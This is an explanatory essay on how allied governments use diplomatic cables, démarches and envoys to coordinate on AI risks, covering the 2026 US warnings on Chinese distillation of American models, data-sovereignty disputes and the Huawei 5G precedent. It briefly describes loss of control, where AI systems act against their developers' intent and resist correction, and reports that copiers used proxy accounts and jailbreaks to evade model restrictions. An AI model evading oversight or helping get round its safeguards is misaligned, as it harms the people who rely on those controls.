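# How allied governments coordinate on AI risks through diplomacy

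## What allied governments coordinate, and who does the work

Allies and close partners use diplomacy to warn each other about AI risks and to agree on what to say and do about them. For example, on 24 April 2026 the US State Department told its embassies and consulates to raise with their host governments what it regards as large-scale copying of American AI models by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It wanted to warn foreign officials against using the copies and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the US government", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. The department sent a separate message to Beijing for delivery to the Chinese government.

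A diplomatic cable is a written instruction or report sent between a foreign ministry and its embassies. A démarche, such as the message to Beijing, is a formal approach in which a diplomat, on instruction from home, puts a position, request or protest to the host government. A diplomat who wants to test an idea without formally proposing it can leave behind a non-paper, an unsigned text for the other side to discuss. When presidents and prime ministers meet, their personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate most of the published text beforehand.

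Two technical terms also recur. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar performance at lower cost. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a cheaper model to reproduce its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The United States objects to outsiders doing it secretly and without permission, on both commercial and safety grounds. The State Department claims in the cable that these campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The White House made similar accusations that week, which the Chinese embassy in Washington called baseless. The State Department concedes that a distilled model does not match the full performance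 of the original.

### Four meanings of coordination

Officials use "coordination" for at least four activities, and much of the confusion about whether allies agree on AI comes from sliding between them.

1. Sharing a concern: an American diplomat tells a counterpart in the host capital what Washington suspects DeepSeek of doing.
2. Using the same words: 35 signatories put their names to a US "AI Opportunity Statement" in June 2026.
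3. Adopting the same rule: Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023, after the United States had done so.
4. Acting together: technical institutes from several countries test the same AI model and compare results.

Governments can share a concern just by meeting. Agreeing on common wording takes somewhat more work, because negotiators have to draft it, but it need not oblige anyone to act. For example, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* in The Indian Express, the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement have "symbolically agreed" on a common purpose and a shared vision with the United States. A common rule is harder to agree on because some country's exporters lose sales, and a parliament or regulator at home has to accept it. Joint action takes staff, money and a willingness to let foreigners see one's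 evidence. Governments don't take these steps in a fixed order. Two institutes can test a model together even if their governments have no common rule.

Allied governments have to coordinate the terms they use for AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from then on refer to "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the staff of the bureau that handles the UN and told them to change the term "in our documents and positions", according to *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. By late October a cable had extended the change to the whole department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with an exception for legal language and historical records, according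 to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something narrower, a system far more capable than people, and the EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence". Negotiators drafting a joint text with the Americans now have to settle which of these it refers to before they settle what it commits anyone to.

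### The risks that governments raise

Cyber attack is probably the easiest risk to raise with another government, because nearly every government already has an agency for it. Models that find and exploit software flaws help attackers as well as defenders, and an attack through one country's network can reach its neighbours. With chemical and biological weapons, officials fear that a model could coach an untrained person through work that once took a specialist. A safeguard missing in one country could then affect all the others.

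Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not intend, and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Some of the bluntest warnings about this come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) contrasts both with the White House, which sees no reason to rein in the technology. It is therefore harder for allies to raise loss of control with Washington than to raise hacking.

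Model theft takes two forms. A thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and so obtain the model itself. In distillation, an imitator reproduces only the model's behaviour, using outputs that can be collected through ordinary-looking customer accounts.

Another concern is dependence on a foreign supplier, even one in an allied country. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month. Before then, Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, responded that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies", as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. Fear of theft is a reason to guard models more closely,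 but each new restriction gives customers abroad another reason to want their own.

In mid-2026 the United States had still not settled what it would coordinate on. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, listed cybersecurity, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes as possible subjects, and spoke of identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). His list did not include weapons or loss of control, though he was speaking at a public event and was clearly giving examples.

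### Who counts as an ally

"Allied" here covers both treaty allies, who have promised to defend each other, and close partners who have not. Diplomats often prefer "like-minded states", meaning governments that cooperate on an issue because their positions are close, whether or not a treaty binds them. The term is loose, and governments it covers may agree about China but disagree about regulation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that too many such efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct.

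Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips, has grown quickly. Its founding declaration is not binding. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed first, in December 2025. Israel and Singapore have no mutual defence treaty with the United States. The EU and others followed, and Mother Jones counted 24 signatories by September 2026. One of them is Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and has also joined the rival AI organisation that China's president, Xi Jinping, launched in July.

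The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters saw the undated draft but could not establish when or whether it would be sent in that form, so it shows only what officials were considering. Still, it suggests that the department does not believe signing is enough to make a country an ally.

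### Who can decide what

An embassy can deliver messages, ask questions, and report the answers home, but it cannot commit its government to anything beyond its instructions. Its diplomats therefore often have to consult the capital before answering a question. The foreign ministry decides whom to approach, in what tone and in which forum, and it usually leads on treaties and joint statements. It has little power over AI itself, since it does not test models or fine developers and seldom makes the final decision on what a country may export.

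Some foreign ministries have added a technology envoy. Denmark sent the first "tech ambassador" to Silicon Valley in 2017, reasoning that large technology companies deserve the kind of attention states get. Envoys mostly rely on persuasion, but the American one also has some formal authority. The State Department's *Delegation of Authority Cyberspace and Digital Policy* gives the cyber ambassador the secretary of state's authority over the approval of submarine cables and a role under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains, though neither power applies directly to frontier models.

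Offices outside the foreign ministry hold the stronger powers. Leaders' offices appoint the sherpas, settle disputes between ministries, and can quickly overturn months of officials' work. Digital ministries draft AI laws. Trade or economy ministries usually grant or refuse export licences. *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026) illustrates the division between diplomats and the officials who handle exports. Asked at his hearing whether the United States should send advanced chips to China, Adam Cassady, the nominee for cyber ambassador, said he had no strong view yet. A Commerce Department official told Congress how many of Nvidia's H200 chips had gone there.

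Intelligence and cyber agencies hold much of the evidence about who has attacked or copied what, and they decide how much of it another government may see. They share it most closely within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026. AI security institutes are newer government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain set up the first in 2023. The institutes can tell ministers and each other what a model will do, but most depend on the developer's cooperation and have no power to stop a release.

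Outsiders can find it hard to tell which office made a decision. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) attributes the June controls on Anthropic's model to the State Department, while Reuters attributes them to the White House. The Commerce Department ordinarily handles controls on commercial technology. A foreign government that wanted the controls lifted would have had to work out which of the three to approach.

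Foreign ministries, such as the US State Department, often carry messages that others wrote, because governments are used to contacting each other through them. They have diplomats in nearly every capital whose job is to meet with the host government. They also keep track of what else is at stake with that government, such as a trade dispute or a military base, so they can judge whether it is a good time to complain. An AI specialist in another department may understand the problem far better but have no standing to raise it abroad.

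In April, the White House publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models the same week the cable went out, and OpenAI had warned members of Congress about DeepSeek as early as February. The position was more awkward in July, when Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sent embassies talking points defending restrictions that had come from the White House. One of them was "There is no government 'magic button.'" Diplomats have no power to make that true, and a host government that has just lost access overnight will want to hear from someone who can promise it won't happen again.

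Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes a different criticism of the April effort. It likens the planned information-sharing and best practices to the measures that failed during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and dismisses the diplomatic message as "a strongly worded letter". The criticism is fair, but it is about the lack of consequences behind the message, which the foreign ministry could never have supplied alone.

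### How the main foreign ministries are organised for AI

The State Department's recent arrangement is the most complicated. Until 2025 the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, created in 2022, led American diplomacy on digital technology and answered to the deputy secretary. In its April 2025 testimony, *Cyber Diplomacy*, Congress's audit office, GAO, said the bureau led and coordinated foreign policy in this area but doubted whether it could find enough trained staff. That same month Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that moved the bureau to the department's economic side, as Defense One reported in *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive called the move a demotion and reported that it had alarmed experts and former officials.

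Much of the security work went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which opened in March 2026 under Anny Vu, previously the senior American diplomat in Beijing. It has five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment, according to the ABC News report in WHEE's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. It reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security, according to ABA Banking Journal's *State Department launches bureau to tackle cybersecurity, AI risks* (2026), while the cyber bureau reports to a different official. Officials said the new bureau deals with the weaponisation of technology by Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and terrorist groups. If any of its offices deals with an American company losing control of its own system, it is presumably the disruptive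 technology office, though this is a guess based on the office's name.

A foreign diplomat with an AI problem therefore has several offices to approach. Helberg runs Pax Silica and the economic side. Cassady, whom the Senate confirmed on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47 in a package of more than 70 nominees, leads what remains of the cyber bureau. Vu handles the threats, and the bureau for international organisations handles the UN. One argument for this arrangement is that AI policy is now largely about chips, minerals and market access, and officials who negotiate those things are better placed on the economic side than in a specialist bureau. But within days of the new bureau's launch, a former cyber diplomat warned in Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) that it may conflict with the existing structure. The ambassador's post was also empty from January 2025 until Cassady's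 confirmation, which left allies without a confirmed American counterpart for more than eighteen months. Matishak reports that the cyber bureau also lost staff and that Cassady's influence is unclear.

Britain has moved its AI work closer to the centre of government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, appointed Kanishka Narayan as the country's first Minister for AI (Sencicle, *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI*, 2026). In August a senior official, Ollie Ilott, took charge of an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). In September Lindy Cameron, formerly high commissioner to India and before that chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, became permanent head of the Foreign Office under Ed Miliband (ETV Bharat, *Britain's Envoy To India Lindy Cameron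 Promoted*, 2026). Her background should make it easier for the diplomats to talk to the cyber agency, but it doesn't give them any say over AI policy that the prime minister's office chooses to keep.

France created an ambassador for digital affairs within its foreign ministry in 2017, but the presidency takes over when the stakes are high. For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron relied on his own special envoy, Anne Bouverot. Japan divides the work among ministries. When it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 effort to agree on principles for advanced AI, the communications ministry did much of the substantive work alongside the diplomats. The AI safety institute that Japan opened in 2024 is part of an agency under the economy ministry.

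The EU is unusual because its diplomatic service represents 27 governments that also conduct their own diplomacy. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole bloc and, through the AI Office set up in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but member states license exports of sensitive technology themselves. American officials therefore have to persuade EU institutions in Brussels to change a rule on models, but the Dutch government to hold back a shipment of chip-making machines.

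## How embassies deliver a government's position

When American officials want the EU to rewrite a rule or the Dutch government to hold back a shipment, they usually begin by sending a cable to the U.S. mission in Brussels or The Hague. Ordinarily, all official contact with a foreign government goes through the diplomatic mission, according to the U.S. State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), part of the manual for American posts abroad. Leaders and specialists also talk directly to their foreign counterparts.

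### From draft to delivery

The fullest public description of a démarche is in the U.S. State Department's *Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), a chapter of its correspondence handbook. The rules on démarches date from 2002 and still mention faxes, so practice has probably changed in places, but the department hasn't abandoned the rules. Its *DipNotes User Manual*, a guide to the software that embassies use for formal notes, refers staff to the same chapter, and a cable leaked in 2025 has the "objective" section that the chapter calls for.

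The content of a démarche can come from the White House, the Commerce Department or any other agency, but only the State Department may instruct an embassy to deliver it. If another agency emails the embassy directly, the embassy should not act on the request unless the State Department has specifically authorised it. Without that rule, a Dutch minister would be more likely to hear one American position from a diplomat and a different one from an export-control official.

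Before the cable goes out, other offices clear it, meaning they read the draft and either agree to it or object. This can involve many people. Officials from three offices drafted the U.S. State Department's *Pakistani Reprocessing Plant* (1978), a secret cable to the embassies in Paris and London. Joseph Nye, the political scientist, then a senior official in the department, approved it. The header lists nine more names, including specialists in nuclear energy, intelligence, Pakistan and Europe, and one official from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was separate from the department. A cable on AI may well need as many people, given how the department now divides the subject.

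If the offices disagree about a draft and can't settle the matter informally, the office in charge of the draft takes the dispute to an official senior to all of them and must pass on the objection. Under the current U.S. State Department manual, the objecting office can also put its case to that official directly.

The department asks drafters to divide the cable into five parts:

1. Objective: what the United States hopes to achieve.
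2. Arguments: the reasons for its position, the counter-arguments the host is likely to make, and suggested rebuttals.
3. Background: pitfalls, and anything that other offices or agencies are sensitive about.
4. Suggested talking points: what the diplomat might say, in conversational language.
5. Written material: what, if anything, to leave behind.

The background in a cable is for the diplomat, who conveys only the talking points to the host government. A drafter can therefore mention in the background that the host's minister has just lost a trade dispute with Washington. A newspaper quoting a leaked cable may be quoting a part that no foreign official was meant to hear. The embassy can rearrange the talking points and leave some out unless Washington insists on exact wording.

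The embassy usually also decides who delivers the message and to whom. Any officer under the ambassador's authority can do it, unless Washington has specified a rank. Hosts pay attention to rank. *demarching orders* (2013), a selection from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's interviews with American diplomats, includes an account by Shirley Barnes, a former State Department director for Western Europe. When she had a message for the French embassy in Washington, she tended to send a desk officer to someone junior there. The French ambassador wanted to hear from the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, or even President Clinton, rather than from her. This attention to rank is awkward for diplomacy on AI, because the person in an embassy who best understands the subject may be fairly junior.

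The host can also challenge what an ambassador says. Henry Kimelman, then US ambassador to Haiti, had instructions to raise the case of an American whom Haitian police had arrested and reportedly beaten, and he did so at the end of his first meeting with President Duvalier. Duvalier replied that he had just watched a television programme in which white jailers beat a black man in Houston, and asked whether Kimelman thought the governor of Texas had ordered it. He added that American marines had trained his people. Washington had probably not given Kimelman a rebuttal.

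The embassy normally leaves something in writing. This might be an aide-memoire, which is a short summary that an officer initials but does not sign, or a non-paper, which contains the talking points as delivered. A classified paper must carry a marking that shows which countries may receive it, such as "Rel. U.K." for Britain. Washington can therefore leave more in writing with one ally than with another. Several governments can also send a joint note, but the State Department says this is rare, partly because the recipient may resent it. Allies who want to press the same government may do better to make their case separately.

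Handing over the paper is the least important part of delivering a démarche, according to Vladimir Lehovich, another of the diplomats ADST interviewed. He remembered a State Department training video in which an officer takes a démarche from the printer, spends the afternoon fighting traffic across a city like Rome, hands the paper over and leaves. Lehovich called this "stupid thinking", because an embassy is supposed to contribute judgement and local knowledge that nobody in Washington has. His point applies strongly to AI, where a diplomat who can't answer the first follow-up question about distillation adds little beyond delivering the paper.

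Afterwards the embassy reports to Washington by official cable. The cable gives the name and title of the person the embassy spoke to, that person's response, and any further action either government needs to take. Under the U.S. State Department's *Telecommunications Handbook*, the ambassador or a designee normally approves the report before it goes out. Washington then compares the answers from different posts and decides whether to try again, perhaps at a higher rank or with more evidence. The 1978 cable was one such follow-up, and it cited five earlier cables, two from Paris and one each from New Delhi, London and Vienna.

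### The cable of 24 April 2026

Reuters has not reported who drafted or cleared the April cable on distillation, but much of its substance seems to have come from the White House. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum on the same subject a day before the cable. Kratsios and the State Department both complain that copying lets foreign companies match, or appear to match, American models at a fraction of the cost, and that it removes safeguards that keep the models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those words echo a 2025 executive order on which AI systems federal agencies may buy, and a foreign official would probably recognise them as American domestic politics.

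The department's stated aim was to warn other governments about the dangers of using the copies and to prepare for later outreach. The warning therefore treated them mainly as possible users. The published extracts don't show the department asking them to ban anything or to reply by a certain date. This makes the message easy to deliver, since a host can listen politely and promise nothing, but it also makes success hard to define. Preparing for later outreach reads like an objective that diplomats would have had no reason to repeat to their hosts.

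Sending Beijing a separate message was sensible, since accusing a supplier's own government requires different arguments, and probably officials of a different rank, than warning a third country about that supplier. The timing was also delicate because President Trump was to visit Xi Jinping in Beijing within weeks, and the two governments had been in a truce over technology since the previous October, as The Straits Times notes. Officials may have softened the Beijing message for that reason, but its text is not public. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusations as baseless, but did not immediately respond to Reuters about the cable. DeepSeek, one of the three companies the department named, did not respond either. On the day of the cable, it released a preview of a new model adapted to Chinese-made Huawei chips, so American diplomats had to make their case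 while DeepSeek was back in the news.

There is almost no public evidence about the rest of the procedure. A leaked cable shows what a ministry ordered, but not what any diplomat said or what came of it. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows which officials heard the April warning, whether embassies left a non-paper, or whether any ministry changed its plans. The embassies' reports would help, though they would record the hosts' answers only as American diplomats understood them. They may also stay secret for a long time, as the State Department did not release the 1978 cable until 2013.

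The leaks are probably also a biased sample. Officials have more reason to leak an instruction they disagree with than one they find routine, so the leaks would underrepresent quiet warnings that allies welcomed.

### What a foreign official could check

The public evidence for the distillation charge is mostly statements by people who say they have seen the underlying evidence. In his memorandum, Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He wrote that they use proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreak the models, meaning that they word their requests to get around the models' restrictions. Distillation on this scale takes millions of queries, according to Axios. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for large-scale distillation of their models. The State Department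 later named the same three.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse of copying their models, and the White House wants American companies to win. A sceptical official in Jakarta, for example, would notice both facts, but they don't make the charge false. Only the companies whose models were copied hold the records of who sent which questions, so any evidence of this kind would have to come from them.

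Still, there is a lot the official could not check. If the accounts ran through proxies, connecting them to a particular Chinese company would require records held by the American companies and possibly by American intelligence. Even then, the records would show only that someone collected the answers, not that a company trained on them. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of such training, because chatbot output is all over the internet and ends up in every developer's training data. It is harder still to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying rather than from its developer's own work.

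The safety claim is the easiest to test, at least in part. DeepSeek has published models that anyone can download, so a government with an AI security institute can measure how often they refuse dangerous requests and compare them with American models, without having to trust Washington. But the State Department claimed that the campaigns *deliberately* remove the safeguards, and a test cannot establish intent, because a developer who copied a model's programming skill without training the copy to refuse anything would end up with much the same product.

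The argument about quality is also of limited help to the Americans. Distilled models do not match the originals, as the department concedes, and Kratsios expected them to become less reliable as American companies get better at blocking the copying. But a ministry that only needs to translate documents may not care, and it can test the cheap model on its own documents.

Kratsios promised to share intelligence about the campaigns, including the tactics, with American AI companies. Neither Axios nor Reuters mentions a similar offer to allied governments. Washington could have used its procedure for marking papers for particular allies, described above, to show a few close partners some of the account records. Those records would have supported the charge better than another round of talking points.

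### The "kill switch" cable and the case against digital sovereignty

On 16 July 2026, Rubio sent embassies worldwide a cable rebutting the talk of a "kill switch" that followed the June ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models. He wrote that "pausing narrow uses" of a powerful technology, or "requiring" a 30-day testing window before its release, is not a kill switch. He did not name Anthropic or refer to the ban, according to *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also did not mention Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of cybersecurity testing. "Requiring" is an odd word for a voluntary scheme and is unlikely to reassure anyone who feared that Washington was tightening its control.

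Rubio was right in the narrow sense that the government has no device that turns off American software abroad. But in June it gave a company an order, and the company suspended the service. Diplomats who stuck to the talking points could not explain that event, which was the one their hosts wanted to discuss.

The rest of the cable was about markets. Digital sovereignty is a state's aim of relying less on foreign technology and keeping it under its own law. Rubio defined it for his diplomats by its effects on American companies, as efforts to restrict their access to foreign markets, make them keep data or operations in the country, charge them for using telecoms networks, or make them follow local rules on matters such as content moderation. He told diplomats to fight these efforts, present American AI products as the best available, and describe building a rival from the ground up as a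 waste of time and money. The cable included the line "They build it. It's yours" about data centres and other infrastructure that American companies would build abroad.

Two European legislators were not persuaded. Christophe Grudler, whose remark about the kill switch appeared above, thought the Americans were "more than willing to use it". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament's largest group, said that Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". She also told Reuters that the administration's repeated threats against countries such as Denmark had created mistrust that rhetoric could not dispel. Both legislators were speaking to a reporter, so their comments do not show what any ministry told an American diplomat.

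Edward Fishman directs a centre on economic power at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He sympathised with the safety reasons for the June restriction, since the models can greatly speed up complex hacking, but he doubted that diplomats could persuade allies to accept the message. The administration had used tariffs and sanctions on friends and adversaries alike, and Europeans feared that if they came to rely on Anthropic and OpenAI, the administration would "use that as an economic weapon against them down the road". If he is right, better talking points would not have helped much, because the allies were reacting to what Washington had done.

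Rubio had begun this campaign well before the June restriction. In August 2025 he told diplomats across Europe to build support for repealing or amending the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large online platforms do more about illegal content. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Rubio orders U.S. diplomats to launch lobbying blitz* (2025), he gave them talking points and suggested changes to the law. He also asked embassies to collect cases of censorship from businesses, civil society and affected individuals. This instruction demanded far more of diplomats than the one on distillation, and one can check whether its goal was met.

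On 18 February 2026 he sent a cable instructing embassies to track proposals that would restrict the flow of data across borders and to oppose unnecessary burdens such as data localisation rules, which require companies to keep a country's data inside that country. He argued that such laws would raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and enable censorship. He gave the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of excessive restriction, and accused China of using infrastructure projects to gain access to other countries' data. Newsmax's *US Orders Diplomats to Fight Data Sovereignty Initiatives* (2026) describes the cable, which Reuters saw.

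To its credit, the department also gave diplomats talking points on an alternative, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States founded in 2022 with Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and others to protect privacy while keeping data moving. James Görgen (2026), in *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*, reads the cable as a defence of large American platforms presented as a matter of principle, and objects that in the forum "the US defines what counts as trusted". That objection seems too quick, since several other governments also founded the forum, but he is right that the cable barely acknowledges that a country may have good reasons of its own to keep its data at home.

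Host governments replied most clearly after a further cable, dated 23 November 2026. In it, Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data is stored. The diplomats had until 19 December to raise it. Rubio objected to SecNumCloud, the French security certificate for cloud services, and to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, and he cited debates in Malaysia as a sign that concern about the law was spreading. The talking points covered the legal checks on such demands. Diplomats were to say that the American law "should not be conflated with China's data access rules", according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*.

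French government sources told Reuters that SecNumCloud is meant to ensure that nobody can seize European cloud data outside a European legal framework (Satter, 2026, *Rubio weist US-Diplomaten zur Verteidigung von Datengesetz an*). The European Commission answered that its proposal strikes the right balance between European technological sovereignty and openness to like-minded partners. In 2025, amid speculation that Washington might bring the Digital Services Act into the trade talks, a Commission spokesman had been blunter: "Our legislation will not be changed." This doesn't prove that the lobbying failed, since governments tend to defend their laws in public whatever they are considering in private, and the November replies came within days of the cable. But there is no public sign that any of them gave way.

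The leaked instructions are all American, although every foreign ministry instructs its embassies. No comparable cable on AI from London, Paris or Tokyo seems to have reached the press. Chinese diplomats presumably have talking points too, and two statements from China's embassy in Washington faintly hint at how they might be worded. Asked about the February cable, the embassy replied that Beijing "has always attached great importance to cybersecurity and data security". In April, it said in response to the distillation dispute that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

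### The order to write "super intelligence"

Outsiders could see diplomats carry out the instruction to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Boston 25 News reports that American representatives used the new term at a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the day after the first email. Nobody has published equally direct evidence that diplomats carried out the other instructions described here.

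Trump told the General Assembly that he hoped the rest of the world would adopt the term "super intelligence", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?*. There is little sign that partners have. In November the EU's bill was still called the Cloud and AI Development Act, though that is weak evidence, because legislators are unlikely to rename a bill at a visiting diplomat's request. A better test will be whether the term appears in a text that an ally has helped to draft.

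### Security warnings and sales pitches

Most of these cables cover more than one subject. In April the State Department combined a safety warning with complaints about stolen intellectual property and political neutrality. In July it combined a rebuttal with promotion of American infrastructure, which Rubio wanted praised for minimising "backdoor risk". The clearance process may be part of the reason. Each office that has to approve a draft can add its own concern, and drafters often find it easier to accept an extra paragraph than to take the dispute to a superior.

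Mixing security warnings with sales promotion makes the warnings easier to dismiss. Someone who hears in April that Chinese models are unsafe, and in July that American models are the best and that building one's own is a waste of money, may reasonably wonder whether the April warning was also about sales. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of a board that oversees the Dutch intelligence services, told Reuters in February that the previous administration had tried to win over European customers, while the current one wants Europeans to "disregard their own data privacy regulations that could hinder American business". Mathilde Velliet, a geopolitics researcher cited by Hindustan Times, warned in November that such campaigns could make Europeans more worried about how close the administration is to the technology companies. The July cable probably had this effect more than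 the others, since Rubio was asking for trust in American suppliers only weeks after the government had cut off one supplier's customers.

A warning can still be true when whoever gives it stands to gain. All governments promote their exporters, and French cloud companies presumably benefit from SecNumCloud, France's security certification for cloud services. It would also be strange for American diplomats to warn against one product and have no answer when the host government asks what to buy instead.

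But the host can't investigate every message, so it has to decide how much attention to give each one. The sender's motives matter most when a claim depends on secret evidence, such as the accusation that three named companies ran the copying campaigns, and less when the host can test the claim itself, such as how easily a DeepSeek model gives dangerous answers. The department could have sent the distillation warning without the complaint about ideological neutrality, attached whatever evidence it could release, and left the sales pitch to its commercial officers. It already keeps its message to Beijing separate from its message to other governments, so it should be able to separate a security warning from an advertisement.

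## Asking allies to avoid a supplier: Huawei and DeepSeek

People outside government still know little about what the April 2026 cable on DeepSeek achieved. From 2018, American officials also pressed allies to keep Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, out of their 5G mobile networks. That earlier campaign was longer and more public, and most of the allies' decisions are now known, so it is a better test of whether diplomatic warnings change what governments do.

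### The case against Huawei

The American argument started from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which appears to oblige Chinese companies to do intelligence work for the state. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the fear was that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on people and steal intellectual property, and might also make the company disable a network to pressure a foreign government. Huawei denies that it would spy for Beijing.

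An ally could not establish that Huawei's equipment was safe by inspecting it, because the worry was about what Beijing might order the company to do later. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) reports that the agencies in Britain and Germany that knew the equipment best thought they could manage the risk. Network operators mostly opposed a ban because they already owned so much of the equipment. Deutsche Telekom estimated in 2020 that replacing its Huawei equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion, and its officers called a ban "Armageddon". But no American company was a serious rival to Huawei in Europe's 5G market, so allies had less reason to suspect the United States of promoting its own companies than they later had with AI.

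Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that the United States would be reluctant to share intelligence with governments that let Huawei into their networks. German officials received a similar warning, though Britain had the most to lose as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. China's ambassador in London hinted in turn that Chinese investment in Britain might suffer, and the German government worried about its carmakers, since Audi and Mercedes sold about a third of their cars in China.

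### From shared wording to "clean countries"

In May 2019 officials from more than 30 countries, the EU and NATO met in Prague to discuss 5G security. *The Prague Proposals* (Prague 5G Security Conference, 2019), the text they produced, says governments should consider whether another country might influence a supplier, a point American diplomats could use. The text was non-binding and named no supplier (Carrier Management, 2019). It was formally a statement by the Czech chairman, so nobody had to sign it. The White House endorsed it at once. Germany also took part in the meeting, and five months later it published security rules that left Huawei free to bid.

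The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 went further by recommending that member states assess each supplier's risk and restrict the riskiest ones in the most sensitive parts of the network. But it was also voluntary. Six years later, the European Commission announced a legal basis for banning high-risk suppliers outright, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission will Huawei und ZTE aus Netzen verbannen* (2026). This suggests that not every member had followed the toolbox.

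The Clean Network was the most ambitious attempt to turn shared concern into a common rule. It grew out of an April 2020 requirement for 5G traffic at American diplomatic facilities. David Fidler of the Council on Foreign Relations describes how Pompeo widened it in August to cover telecoms networks, app stores, apps, cloud computing and undersea cables. The State Department claimed at the time that over thirty countries were participating. By the end of the year, ShareAmerica (2020), a US government website, reported 53 "Clean Countries and Territories" and 180 telecoms companies.

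These numbers are a poor guide to bans. Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, found that only six of 70 of the world's larger economies had fully banned Huawei from 5G by October 2021. Company pledges were no more reliable. Telefónica declared itself a "Clean Path" company and said it would stop using untrusted vendors in the "near future", but in November 2026 it was still using Huawei technology in Germany, according to *5G* (2026), a report by the German news agency dts.

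### What four allies did

The United States made its case against Huawei to Australia, Britain, Germany and Hungary, and each country reached a different decision. The table also includes the date of the American chip rule because the British decision depended on it.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Australia | Bans Huawei from 5G |
| October 2019 | Germany | Publishes security rules that leave Huawei eligible |
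| January 2020 | United Kingdom | Keeps Huawei out of the core of 5G networks and caps its share of the rest at 35 per cent |
| May 2020 | United States | Cuts Huawei off from chips made with American tools |
| July 2020 | United Kingdom | Bans new purchases after December 2020 and orders removal by the end of 2027 |
| October 2021 | Hungary | Uses Huawei without apparent restrictions |
| July 2024 | Germany | Agrees with operators to remove Huawei from the core by the end of 2026 and from critical management systems by the end of 2029 |

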